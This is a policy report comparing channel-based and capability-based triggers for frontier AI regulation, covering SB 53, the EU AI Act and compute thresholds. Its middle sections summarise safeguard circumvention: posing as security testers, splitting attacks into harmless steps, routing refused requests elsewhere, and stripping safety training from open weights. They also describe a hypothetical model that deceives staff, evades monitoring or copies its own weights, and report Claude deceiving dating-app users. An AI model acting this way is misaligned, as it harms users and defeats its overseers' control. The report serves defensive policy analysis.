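# Regulating AI by distribution channel or by model capability

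## How AI models reach users and what a regulatory trigger is

A regulatory trigger is the fact that brings a model, service or company under a rule on advanced artificial intelligence. Some triggers concern distribution, such as opening a chatbot to the public or publishing a model for download. Others concern the model itself, usually how much computation went into training it or how well it performs on tests of dangerous skills such as hacking. The European Union and California use both kinds, often in the same law.

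The choice between regulating by capability and regulating by distribution channel matters because capability and distribution can vary independently. A company can release a weak model to a hundred million people, or keep a very strong one for its own staff. In *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, Toh and Jain (2026) separate the decision about how capable a system may become from the decision about who may obtain a given capability and on what terms.

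### Lending a model and handing it over

Each AI model discussed here is a very large file of numbers, called weights, that are set during training. A computer that loads the weights can answer users' requests. *Structured Access* (Shevlane 2022) points out that such a file is both information, which people can inspect, copy and share, and a tool, which they can use. A developer can give away the file or keep it on its own servers and let people use the model remotely.

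Shevlane calls the controlled version of this structured access. It combines limits on use (who may use the model, and for what) with limits on modification and copying. Limits on use do little alone, because a user who can retrain the model can train the restrictions out of it. Publishing most of a system and holding back one piece doesn't help much either. Microsoft researchers feared that their chatbot DialoGPT would give offensive replies, so they released the model without the final code that produces text. Some users couldn't use it, while others completed the chatbot with substitute code they found online.

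A year later, Solaiman (2023), in *The Gradient of Generative AI Release*, set out six levels of access: fully closed, staged release, hosted access, cloud or API access, downloadable, and fully open. More open levels let outside researchers examine more but leave the developer with less control. Solaiman treated gating, or selecting who gets access, as a further choice that developers can combine with several of these levels. Staged release describes the timing of access more than its level. In 2019, for example, OpenAI released its language model GPT-2 in four sizes over nine months.

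A legal rule can group most of the ways AI models reach users into five channels: internal use, restricted access, API or enterprise access, consumer apps and open weights. Fully open release, which adds the training data and code, raises the same control problems as open weights.

### The five channels

**Internal use** means making a system available only inside the organisation that developed it, as Kwon and Casper (2026) define it in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*. It differs from development because the system is already doing real work. Staff often get access that no customer would, including "helpful-only" versions that comply with any request, and companies may let a model change experimental code or launch training runs. The developer can monitor and stop all this, but outsiders see almost nothing because there are no customers to complain and no product for journalists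 or competitors to test. Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026) observe in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* that developers increasingly use highly capable models internally to automate AI research.

Under **restricted access**, the model stays on the provider's servers and only vetted users may send it requests. OpenAI's early handling of GPT-3 came close to this. The company approved users and sorted proposed uses into those it considered safe (extracting keywords from a passage), those it banned (spam) and those it judged case by case (writing social media posts). Restricting access lets a provider know who its users are, monitor them and cut them off. But as Solaiman noted, the provider cannot fully check whether an approved user shares a screen or a password. Vetting the people who download a model gives even less control, because any of them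 can pass the file on, which is a good reason to keep the term "restricted access" for hosted models.

**API or enterprise access.** An API, or application programming interface, lets a customer's software send requests to the hosted model. Customers can build products on it, so end users may be dealing with a firm that has never trained a model. *Beyond Release* (Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues, 2025) describes how providers can monitor the traffic, limit its rate and block accounts. Some providers also let customers fine-tune the model, or train it further on their own data. Fine-tuning can override safeguards even when the provider keeps the weights, sometimes without the customer intending it. Toh and Jain reply that a provider can detect such tampering and revoke it. Providers do have that ability, but they may not check for tampering.

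**Consumer app.** The user types into a ready-made interface and receives answers. The provider can filter requests, suspend accounts and replace the model without telling anyone. Users get round the safeguards, for example by rewording a request or splitting it into harmless-looking steps, and attackers still succeed at a high rate, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). The safeguards stay in place, however, and the provider still holds the model, so it can repair the weakness for every user at once. This channel stands out for its reach, because a good interface lets people with no technical skill use the model, including those with bad intentions.

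With **open weights**, the user receives the model file, and the developer can neither monitor its use on a private machine nor recall the copy. Hosting platforms such as Hugging Face can take a model down, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* considers a real obstacle for casual misusers, but not for motivated ones who find or keep another copy. Users can also remove safeguards at little cost. Toh and Jain cite an experiment in which researchers undid the safety training of Meta's Llama 2-Chat 70B for under $200 of computing. Testing the published model for safety therefore gives a regulator little information about the versions that other people make from it. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* describes the resulting risks as spreading "internationally and irreversibly".

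Open models are not always easy to run. Solaiman and colleagues estimated that running Meta's Llama 3.1 405B locally would take at least eight specialised chips costing about $200,000, although users can also rent hardware, and small models derived from DeepSeek's R1 run on a personal computer. Open models also have substantial benefits, since people can keep sensitive data on their own machines, adapt a model to a neglected language, or study its workings without asking permission. The danger they pose depends largely on how capable they are. The UK government's AI institute found the best open models only four to seven months behind the best closed ones in cyber capabilities, according to Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026).

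| Channel | What the user receives | Who can monitor use | Can users remove safeguards? | Can the provider withdraw access? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internal use | Answers and actions, often with wide permissions | The developer only | Often the developer has already reduced them | Yes |
| Restricted access | Answers, for vetted users | The provider, which knows each user | No, unless the provider allows changes | Yes |
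| API or enterprise access | Answers, delivered to other software | The provider; the customer sees its own users | Sometimes, through fine-tuning | Yes |
| Consumer app | Answers | The provider | No, but users can get round them | Yes |
| Open weights | The weights themselves | Nobody, when the model runs on private hardware | Yes, often cheaply | No |

One model can be distributed through several channels at once. DeepSeek, for example, offered its v3 model both for download and through its own API. A model can also change channels against its developer's plans. Stability AI began by hosting its image generator Stable Diffusion, but the weights leaked 12 days later. A channel trigger therefore applies to something a company does with a model, and one model may set off several such triggers or none.

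### Trigger, duty and exemption

A trigger determines only whether a rule applies. A duty is what the company must do when it applies, and an exemption excludes some cases that the trigger would otherwise cover. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) contains a simple example of each. The full text is in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an entry in an archive of AI laws.

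- **Trigger:** a developer comes under the law by training a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations.
- **Duty:** it must publish a transparency report before or at the moment it deploys a new model of this kind.
- **Exemption:** giving an outsider access mainly in order to develop or evaluate the model does not count as deployment, so the developer can bring in testers before the report is out.

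A trigger is best judged together with the duty it imposes. A mistaken trigger does little harm if the company only has to send a notice, but much more if it has to keep the model off the market. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) defends a rough numerical trigger on the condition that it works as an initial filter. Under this proposal, a company that crosses the threshold would have to notify the regulator and test the model, and the test results would then inform which protective measures it needs.

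Most real rules combine several triggers. SB 53 selects models by amount of computation, but its heavier duties fall only on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. The revenue test is an entity trigger, which depends on the company rather than on any model. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) proposes making entity triggers the main ones, with annual spending on AI research as one candidate. SB 53 also takes the channel into account. A transparency report is due when a developer deploys a model to third parties, while large developers must separately send the state summaries of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, by default every three months. The EU's AI Act presumes "systemic risk" above 10^25 operations, but the detailed report on such a model is due only when the provider places the model on the market, the legal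 term for first making it available in the Union.

A rule can also cover models based on capability but exempt some based on how they are distributed. *Open weight models excluded from US frontier model review* (Hess, 2026) reports that the US government's voluntary review of advanced models leaves out open-weight models from US companies. It was still unclear in October which other models the review covers, as the administration had not released the framework (Conner, 2026, *The Many Open Questions*).

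### Why a trigger is usually a proxy

Legislators who want to prevent a catastrophe would ideally regulate exactly the models that could cause one. Nobody can measure that risk directly, especially before a model exists, so drafters use a proxy, which is something easier to observe that usually accompanies the risk. A minimum age for buying alcohol, for example, uses age as a proxy for maturity. Even Ball and Ramakrishnan, who criticise computation as a trigger, do not object to proxies in general.

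Proxies are easier to administer and explain, and companies can better predict whether a rule will cover them, according to *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026). Under SB 53, California's Department of Technology must consider similar qualities when it reviews the law's definitions each year: whether a developer can know before training that the law will apply, how simple the determination is, and whether outsiders can verify it. But according to *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), thresholds centre on what people can measure, even where that captures only part of the risk.

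A trigger is over-inclusive when it catches models that pose little risk, and under-inclusive when it misses models that pose a lot. Lowering a numerical threshold catches more low-risk models, while raising it misses more high-risk ones. Channel triggers can also make both errors. A rule for every public chatbot would cover a homework helper built on a small model, but would miss the strongest model in the world while its developer used it only in-house.

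The most common numerical proxy is training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). FLOP is an amount of computation, which *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* compares to the distance a car has travelled, while FLOP per second is a chip's speed. Heim and Koessler calculate that one Nvidia A100, a chip widely used for AI, performs about 1.9 × 10^20 operations in a week at full speed. At that rate, reaching California's threshold of 10^26 FLOP would take about 53,000 of these chips ten weeks.

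A model's abilities can change a good deal while the amount of computation used to train it barely changes. Fine-tuning usually needs far less computation than the original training run. Distillation trains one model on the outputs of a stronger one, which passes on some of the stronger model's ability. Because this requires only the stronger model's answers, a competitor can reduce a hosted model's lead without access to its weights. Inference compute is the computation a model uses to answer a request after training. In 2024 OpenAI released o1, which gave better answers the more computation it spent on a question, together with the much smaller o1-mini. Ball and Ramakrishnan note that o1-mini outperformed many leading models in coding and mathematics, although it almost certainly fell below 10^26 operations, so a threshold set at that level would be under-inclusive.

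A capability threshold applies to models that test above a certain level of ability in a field such as hacking or biology. It is more directly tied to the danger, but it can be applied only when there is a model to test and a test that people trust.

### Two tests for any trigger

Heim and Koessler list six features that make training compute a useful basis for regulation. Several concern convenience and cost. Two others, "risk-tracking" and "difficulty of circumvention", directly affect whether a trigger can address catastrophic harm, and these criteria apply just as well to distribution channels.

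Risk-tracking is how closely a trigger matches the ways a finished model could lead to disaster. For example, a terrorist might download the weights, or a model inside a laboratory might tamper with its own monitoring. A trigger that tracks risk well applies before the harm occurs in such cases and seldom applies in others.

Difficulty of circumvention depends on what a company must give up to stay outside the rule. Heim and Koessler argue that a developer who cuts training compute to stay under the threshold will generally end up with a less capable and so less dangerous model, which is part of what the regulator wants. The argument is weaker when better methods produce the same capability with less compute, and it does not cover companies that choose favorable ways to count their compute. Ball and Ramakrishnan ask whether failed training runs and the compute used to generate artificial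 training data should count toward the total. While such questions are unsettled, companies have room to report a figure just below the threshold.

Avoiding a channel-based rule defeats its purpose more for some channels than for others. A company that avoids a rule on open weights by not publishing them can still monitor and withdraw the model, which is most of what such a rule is meant to ensure. A company can avoid a rule on consumer apps by selling API access to another firm that builds the app. The public then uses the same model, but neither company has to comply unless the rule also covers the second firm.

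## Tracing catastrophic harm through each channel

Someone drafting an AI rule has to decide which harm it should prevent, then identify where that harm arises. A rule to prevent a pandemic started with a chatbot's help needs a different trigger from one to prevent teenagers' dependence on chatbots, because the pandemic requires only one capable user, while the number of people harmed by dependence grows with the size of the audience. California and the European Union define the gravest risks differently, which affects what a rule can cover.

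### What the law counts as a catastrophe

SB 53 defines catastrophic risk by the size of the harm and by what the model does. In AGORA's copy of the act, the harm must come from a single incident to which the model materially contributes. The definition excludes risks from lawful federal government activity and from information that people could find elsewhere in much the same form.

The EU AI Act's *Article 3* ties systemic risk to "high-impact capabilities", meaning those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced general-purpose models. The risk must also have a significant impact on the EU market, either through the model's reach or through harm to health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, part of a voluntary code of practice that helps providers comply with the Act, lists four risks that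 every signatory must consider.

| | California's SB 53 | EU code of practice |
|---|---|---|
| Size of harm | More than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or over $1 billion in property damage or loss | No figure |
| Weapons | Expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon | Enabling attacks or accidents with such weapons, for example by lowering the barriers for malicious actors |
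| Cyberattacks and crime | A cyberattack, murder, assault, extortion or theft by a model without meaningful human oversight | Enabling large-scale, sophisticated cyberattacks |
| Loss of control | A model evades its developer or user | Humans can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model |
| Manipulation | Not listed | Distorting the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or high-stakes decision-makers |

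Under California's wording, the cyberattack clause might not apply if a gang used a model to black out a region but approved each step of the attack, however large the damage. The words "single incident" also exclude harm that builds up over millions of conversations.

The code describes some risks as "reach-dependent", meaning they grow as more people use the model. Others have "asymmetric impact", because a few actors or events can cause disproportionate damage. Rules about audience size suit reach-dependent risks much better, but the four pathways below mostly concern asymmetric ones.

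### Misuse through hosted access

When the model stays on the provider's servers, a rule can take effect when a user applies for access, when a request arrives, and when an account's activity over several days begins to look like an attack. The provider can also cut the user off after an attack has started. A channel trigger for restricted access, APIs or consumer apps applies as soon as the first outsider uses the model. A capability trigger can apply earlier, once the model has been tested, and can require stricter screening for stronger models.

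In the best-documented early case, Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, detected an espionage operation in September 2025 and attributed it to a Chinese state-sponsored group. According to Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), the group targeted roughly 30 organisations, including technology companies and government agencies, and broke into a handful. Claude carried out 80 to 90 percent of the tactical work. In one typical sequence, Claude spent one to four hours finding and exploiting a weakness, and the human operator spent two to ten minutes reviewing its findings and approving the attack.

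The operators told Claude that they worked for legitimate security firms and were testing defences. Their software split each attack into small technical tasks that looked harmless on their own. Anthropic eventually detected the campaign because the activity was sustained, then spent ten days mapping the operation and banning accounts. A duty to screen individual requests would therefore have offered little protection without a duty to look for patterns across them. The campaign probably would not have met California's cyberattack clause even if it had done enough damage, because humans approved the main steps.

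Later cases were larger. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026:

- **Russian espionage.** A group whose activity matched public reporting on the Russian hackers known as Midnight Blizzard targeted more than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and the rest of Europe. When security software recognised the group's malware, AI agents rewrote it until it escaped detection. The group also took more than 300,000 national identity records from a North African government authority.
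- **Mass data theft.** Suspected affiliates of the extortion collective ShinyHunters broke into software companies to reach their customers' data. One affiliate extracted data belonging to about 200 organisations through a single provider. The same affiliate collected login tokens for more than 40 corporate networks in about 34 hours, with AI agents doing nearly all the work.
- **Automated search for software flaws.** A Chinese-speaking team that included two undergraduates targeted roughly fifty organisations. One of its automated workflows produced more than a dozen possible unknown flaws in network equipment in a month.

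Anthropic attributes no deaths or billion-dollar losses to these intrusions. The intrusions show that small groups can now run operations that used to need many skilled people, but they do not meet California's definition of a catastrophe.

All these attackers used Anthropic's Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models. The company found no malicious cyber activity on its stronger Fable and Mythos models. Safeguards and restricted access may have kept attackers off the stronger models, or the attackers may not have needed them. A capability threshold that covered only the strongest models would not have applied to any of the intrusions listed above.

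A single success in biology could more easily meet the statutory definitions. Anthropic describes five cases of scientists using Claude for research that could also support weapons development, though it does not say they intended harm. In one, an automated filter blocked help with a grant application for research to make the chikungunya virus more transmissible and better at evading immunity. The researchers used Claude through a platform that served dozens of life scientists in regions where Anthropic offers no service. The platform's developer set it up to send a competitor's model the requests that Claude would refuse, and regained access to Claude within days of a ban.

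In another case, the filters confined a researcher working on avian influenza to Anthropic's weakest models. They did not stop a reseller's customer from using the much stronger Opus 5 to draft, in about an hour, a complete grant application on how poxviruses evade the immune system. The stated aim was to weaken the virus, but the same knowledge could help someone strengthen one. Anthropic concluded that the only safe way to offer frontier biological capabilities is through trusted-user programmes. A rule based on this conclusion would restrict access to models above a capability threshold.

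Whether someone uses a chat app or an API seems to matter little for hacking. In *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, Guru, Moix and Klein (2026) studied 832 accounts that Anthropic banned between March 2025 and March 2026. They scored each account from 0 to 100 based on the threat the user posed, the model's contribution and the actual or potential impact. The share of accounts at medium risk or higher rose from 33 percent in the first half of the year to 56 percent in the second, although better detection may explain part of the rise. Users of the chat interface, the API and the coding tools had statistically indistinguishable risk profiles, which gives regulators little reason to treat a chat app more leniently than an API in rules against cyberattacks. The study covered only one company's hosted models, so it provides no evidence about open weights.

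Rules for hosted access also tend to assume that the provider knows its customers. One hacktivist ran a month-long campaign against European political parties, media and think tanks using only stolen API keys, mixing the requests with those of the keys' owners. The provider could still disable the keys, but if it had checked the registered customer's identity, it would have found a legitimate business.

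### What provider reports leave out

This record comes from one company monitoring its own service. Anthropic chose its most notable cases for publication, and Guru and colleagues studied only accounts with enough detail to classify. Neither includes attackers who escaped notice. Some business customers also have agreements that the provider will not retain their requests, and the chikungunya platform used such a service to hide content.

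Nobody can produce a comparable record for downloaded models, because no provider receives the requests. A longer list of incidents for hosted models than for open ones may therefore reflect how much easier it is to observe misuse of hosted models. The difference doesn't show that open weights are safer, or that a similar amount of misuse is happening unseen.

### Misuse of downloaded weights

One of Anthropic's cases gives a glimpse of AI use that providers usually can't see. A subscriber, probably a consultant in Bamako, used Claude to build a surveillance platform for Mali's state intelligence service. The platform monitored roughly 25 million SIM cards and could compile a dossier on any phone number without a warrant. The finished platform ran on local models on its own premises, so Anthropic's ban on the subscriber's account stopped the design work but didn't affect the platform. Anthropic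 learned of the local models only because the builder had used Claude, a hosted model, to write the software.

For open weights, the last good moment to act is just before publication. Afterwards, governments can still prosecute misusers or control other things an attacker needs, such as laboratory materials, but they cannot recall the weights. A rule triggered by publishing weights applies in time, whereas rules triggered by offering an API or consumer app may never apply.

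A capability trigger can also work at this point if the tests cover the model without its safeguards, since users can remove them. The European Commission's code requires evaluators to draw out a model's abilities as skillfully as the misusers they have in mind would. It also mentions initially withholding the weights as a possible safety measure.

SB 53 distinguishes less between channels. Its definition of "deploy" covers making a model available to others for use, modification or copying. Publishing the weights and opening a chat service therefore require the same transparency report, even though the developer can later withdraw only the chat service.

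### Theft of weights

A thief who copies a model's weights gets the same kind of file as someone who downloads an open model, but the developer never decides to release it, so rules triggered by release do not apply. The thief is also unlikely to comply with transparency reporting requirements. A rule can prevent the harm only while the developer still has sole possession of the weights, which may be long before the model has any customers.

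Compute thresholds fit this timing well. Under SB 53, a company becomes a frontier developer when it starts a training run that it intends to take past the threshold. If it also meets the revenue test, its published safety framework must describe how it protects unreleased weights, so the duty can apply before there are any weights to steal.

*Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the US research organisation RAND, identified 38 ways of attacking a developer to obtain weights and set out five levels of security according to the attackers each could withstand. The EU code mentions the report as relevant guidance. The code's signatories must protect their models at least against insiders and against outside groups comparable to ten experienced professionals working for several months with up to €1 million. They must also consider any other attackers they expect, which for the most capable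 models could include states.

That measure defines an attacker's strength largely by human labour. It has probably become outdated quickly, since AI did most of the tactical work in the 2025 espionage campaign. A few people with good AI agents may now be able to do what the code's drafters expected would take ten.

In 2026 a Russian-speaking criminal tricked an AI vendor's automated testing system into giving up its API keys, then attacked about thirty AI companies in roughly four days. Anthropic reports that the attacker wanted a pre-release Claude model and tried more than a dozen routes without success. Getting access would have been less serious than stealing the weights, because a provider can cancel a stolen key. The case still shows that criminals are looking for unreleased models and that suppliers and testers can be a way in. It does not rule out thefts of weights that developers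 have missed or not disclosed.

SB 53's reporting duty comes late for this pathway. The act counts unauthorised access to model weights, or their theft, as a critical safety incident only if it results in death or bodily injury. If a developer's strongest model were stolen, the developer could have no duty to report the theft on that ground until someone was hurt. A rule meant to prevent the harm would require developers to report the theft itself.

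The EU code ends its security duties when a developer publishes the weights, and exempts any model less capable than one already available for download. The exemption is sensible because a thief gains little from stealing a model that is worse than a free alternative. It also sets a capability threshold that rises as open models improve, so that it covers more of the closed models over time. But a closed model can be weaker than an open one overall and still be stronger in biology, so any rule that copies the exemption should specify which capabilities to compare.

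### Loss of control inside the developer

In this pathway, the danger comes from the model's own conduct. A model might use its wide permissions inside the company to deceive staff or copy its weights elsewhere. The EU code counts such copying as an insider threat. Once a copy is outside the company, the developer has lost control of the weights, much as if a human had stolen them.

A rule can apply before the model starts work and each time the developer gives it wider permissions. After that, the developer can stop the model only if someone notices the problem in time. Triggers for APIs, consumer apps and open weights don't cover an unreleased model, but a trigger for internal use can, as can a compute threshold or a test of the model's ability to act autonomously or evade oversight. Such tests are less reliable here because a deceptive model may hide its abilities, a risk the code requires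 evaluators to minimise.

The EU AI Act leaves a gap because its definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they are placed on the market. The code of practice partly fills this gap. Signatories agree to run lighter tests throughout a model's life at points they choose, such as when training reaches a given amount of compute or when different people get access. They must complete the full risk assessment by the time the model goes on the market, but the developer may already have used it internally for months.

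California's act covers more of what happens inside the company. Large developers must describe how they review safeguards before using a model extensively in-house. All frontier developers must report a model that deceives them to subvert their controls or monitoring, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows materially increased catastrophic risk. They must report it even if nobody has been injured. The act is therefore better at giving early warning of a deceptive model than of stolen weights, though the developer still has to detect the deception.

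Past misuse is only indirect evidence about this pathway. In the 2025 campaign, Claude carried out long chains of actions with little supervision, but towards goals that people had set. It also invented findings, including login details that did not work, which Anthropic considered an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks at the time.

### Harms that grow with the number of users

Consumer reach matters most when each user faces a small risk. A companion app that harmed one user in 10,000 would harm 10,000 people if it had 100 million users. Dependence on chatbots, manipulation and harm to minors all follow roughly this pattern. Recital 110 of the EU AI Act reflects this by treating systemic risk as increasing with a model's reach as well as its capabilities.

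An expert attacker needs only one working account. Cutting the number of users from 100 million to one million would greatly reduce the harm from the companion app, but it would barely hinder a determined virologist, who would make sure to get an account. A larger audience is more likely to include someone dangerous, but its size is a poor guide to how much damage that person could do.

A model can also reach many people without its provider running a popular app. A studio in China used Claude to operate more than 4,700 fake personas on a network of dating apps, which advertised their service as fully human. Over two weeks in April 2026, the personas exchanged messages with at least 25,000 people. Claude's instructions looked like those for an ordinary companion app, with no sign of the deception or the business model. Claude stayed in character even when users disclosed serious illness.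 The studio obtained the model through API resellers, so a regulatory trigger for this kind of harm has to cover the company that runs the app.

Maldonado, in *AI’s Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too*, argues for keeping frontier laws focused on exceptional capabilities and addressing harms such as discrimination and surveillance through laws on how people use AI. This division works well for California's definition of catastrophe but less well in the EU, because one of the EU's four systemic risks is large-scale manipulation, which depends on both the model's capabilities and its audience.

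The table shows where each pathway can begin, with a further row for harm through mass use.

| Pathway | Internal use | Restricted access | API or enterprise access | Consumer app | Open weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misuse through hosted access | Possible by the developer's own staff | Possible by approved users or through stolen accounts | Yes, including through stolen keys and resellers | Yes, through ordinary or false accounts | Only where a company also hosts the model |
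| Misuse of downloaded weights | No, unless the weights leak | No, unless the weights leak | No, unless the weights leak | No, unless the weights leak | Yes, with no way to recall copies |
| Theft of weights | Yes, even before the model has customers | Yes | Yes | Yes | No, since anyone can download them |
| Loss of control inside the developer | Yes, especially with wide permissions | Only through the developer's own use | Only through the developer's own use | Only through the developer's own use | Only through the developer's own use |
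| Harm through mass use | Little | Little | Yes, through customers' products | Yes, directly | Yes, through products built on the model |

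## Setting a training-compute threshold

A compute threshold can apply before a model has any users, so it is one of the few triggers suited to the risks of weight theft and loss of control inside the developer. The European Union and three American states already use one, and two federal drafts would add another. Two laws with the same threshold can cover different models if they count different operations, though most of the public argument is about the number itself.

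### Estimating training compute

For most language models, developers can estimate training compute with a short formula:

C = 6ND

C is the number of operations, N is the number of parameters (the individual numbers that make up the weights) and D is the number of tokens (words or parts of words) in the training data. The 6 is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each token. Processing the token takes about two, a multiplication and an addition, and working out how to adjust the parameters afterwards takes about four more.

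Suppose a developer trains a model with 100 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens:

6 × 10^11 × (1.5 × 10^13) = 9 × 10^24 FLOP

The model falls just under the EU's threshold of 10^25. Training it on 20 trillion tokens would bring the total compute to 1.2 × 10^25, which is over the EU threshold but only about an eighth of California's 10^26. Reaching California's threshold would take about 167 trillion tokens.

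Many recent models use only some of their parameters for each token, a design called mixture of experts. For these models, N is the number of active parameters. A trillion-parameter model that uses 50 billion parameters for each token needs about half as much training compute as the 100-billion-parameter model above, if both train on the same data, even though its file is ten times as large.

A developer chooses the number of parameters and training tokens before training starts, so it can usually tell in advance whether it will cross a compute threshold. The EU AI Act relies on this in Article 52, which requires a provider to notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold or of learning that it will.

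An outsider who doesn't know N and D can estimate training compute by multiplying the number of chips by their speed and the length of the run. According to leaked data in Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, OpenAI trained GPT-4 on around 25,000 Nvidia A100 chips for 90 to 100 days. At full speed, those chips would have performed between 6 and 7 × 10^25 operations. Chips in a large cluster spend much of their time waiting for data, and if these averaged a third of full speed, the total was about 2 × 10^25. Both estimates fall between the EU and California thresholds. For a model closer to a threshold, the assumed speed could decide whether the law applies, so a regulator would need the developer's or cloud provider's records.

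### Deciding which operations count

In pre-training, a model learns to predict text using a huge collection of writing. Developers then improve it with fine-tuning and with reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and learns to repeat what scored well. Published estimates of training compute usually cover only the final pre-training run, and *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* found no agreed standard for measuring the total.

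The EU AI Act and California's SB 53 both count more than the original training run toward their compute thresholds. Recital 111 of the EU AI Act includes compute used for pre-training, fine-tuning and generating synthetic data, which is training material that another model produces. SB 53 includes the original run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification by the developer.

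Heim and Koessler recommended in 2024 that regulators count only pre-training compute. They argued that research on how performance improves with compute had measured pre-training, and that fine-tuning usually added only about 1 percent to the total, or 14 percent in the largest case they knew of. Developers also fine-tune the same model many times, so regulators would have to remeasure its compute each time. But their paper also cited estimates that improvements made after pre-training can raise performance as much as a 5- to 20-fold increase in training compute would.

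Reinforcement learning has since become much more important, which weakens the case for leaving it out. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, published the company's figures for pre-training loss in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). Pre-training loss measures how poorly a model predicts text before any reinforcement learning. According to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026), three successive models, Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet, had nearly identical loss. Yet they scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's internal index of capabilities. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than its reasoning model o3 but also a lower score on the index, 137 compared with 149.

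Anthropic did not test all these models under the same settings, so the three-point gap may mean little. The larger gaps suggest that counting only pre-training would leave out the stage responsible for much of the improvement. Kaplan warns that a limit on pre-training alone could also encourage developers to shift effort into the uncounted stage and could create new safety risks.

A law also has to specify how to count compute when a company builds on someone else's model. If the count includes the original training, a small firm that fine-tunes an open model trained with 2 × 10^26 operations could be classed as a frontier developer. If it includes only the fine-tuning, the firm could make a dangerous change without taking on any duties. SB 1047, a California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, would have set a second threshold for fine-tuning. Using more than 3 × 10^25 operations to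 fine-tune a covered model would have produced a new covered model, while using less would have produced only a derivative of the original.

A definition that settles these points might read as follows:

> "Training compute" means all operations that a developer performs, or pays others to perform, to produce a model's weights. It includes pre-training, fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and generating training data. A company that modifies another developer's model is responsible for the result once its own operations exceed [number].

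### The thresholds in current law

The United States set the first compute threshold in October 2023, in an executive order by President Biden. Companies training a model with more than 10^26 operations had to notify the government, describe how they protected the weights and share the results of safety tests. The order set a lower threshold of 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences such as DNA. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but state legislators kept the 10^26 threshold. Maldonado points out that no model on the market had crossed that threshold when Biden's officials chose it, and sees no strong technical basis for it.

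| Law | Threshold | What crossing it does | Who can change the number | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 51 | 10^25 | Creates a presumption of systemic risk, which the provider can contest | The European Commission | In force |
| California, SB 53 | 10^26 | Makes the company a frontier developer, with the strictest duties above $500 million in annual revenue | The legislature | In force |
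| New York, RAISE Act | 10^26 | Follows California's wording since the amendments of March 2026 | The legislature | Enacted |
| Illinois, SB 315 | 10^26 | Matches California's definition | The legislature | Signed in July 2026 |
| Great American AI Act | 10^26 | Matches California's definition | Congress | Bipartisan House draft |

The EU threshold is ten times lower than California's, but a provider can rebut the presumption it creates by showing that its model is less capable than the most advanced ones. The Commission can also designate models on other grounds, which are better classed with capability thresholds. In California, a company above the threshold cannot avoid the rules by arguing that its model is harmless, and the state cannot extend them to a dangerous model below it.

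California's legislators chose a rigid threshold. Amendments to SB 53 removed models below the compute threshold and struck out the Attorney General's power to adjust by regulation which developers the bill covers, according to an analysis for the California State Assembly. The Department of Technology now makes recommendations to the legislature instead, with the first report due by 1 January 2027, according to the State of California's *Report Section 22757.14 of the Business and Professions Code*.

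Legislators narrowed New York's RAISE Act when they adopted California's wording. The original act covered distilled models and had a further test based on $100 million in computing costs. The March amendments removed both provisions. A distilled model now has to exceed 10^26 operations itself to count as a frontier model.

All three state laws may still change. *California State Politics AI Safety Overview* (Moses, 2026) notes that a US Department of Justice task force is targeting California's AI laws, among others. California's governor, meanwhile, has proposed going further, with mandatory outside testing and a state power to order an emergency shutdown (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026). A badly placed threshold would matter much more if it triggered those measures than it does when it triggers a transparency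 report.

In Washington, a second draft bill, written by Anthropic and leaked in October 2026, would set the threshold at 10^25 operations. Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, said the company had shared it with a small number of congressional offices, as quoted in Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (2026). David Sacks, a former AI adviser to President Trump, objected that the bill would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley", as 24/7 Wall St. reported in *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026). In late November he added that leading models use roughly 10^27 operations, a hundred times the proposed threshold, according to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026).

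China has no compute threshold in force, though Heim and Koessler mention an early draft of a Chinese AI law that listed training compute among the criteria for "critical AI".

### The case for compute as a first filter

Transformer's 2024 essay *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril* defends the same kind of initial filter as Heim and Koessler do, in which training compute determines which models are tested, and whether governments restrict those models depends on the results.

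The main argument for this approach is that tests for skills such as weapons design are slow and expensive. Without some filter, every startup would have to run them on every new model, including thousands that could not plausibly be dangerous. Large training runs are expensive too, so the companies above a compute threshold can afford the tests. Heim and Koessler make the same point, and add that cloud companies can confirm how much computing a customer used without learning the details of the model.

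Another advantage of a compute threshold is that regulators can apply it before a model is released, when the number of users is still unknown. Researchers have found that loss falls fairly smoothly as training compute rises, so the amount of compute planned for a model gives some idea of what the finished model will be like.

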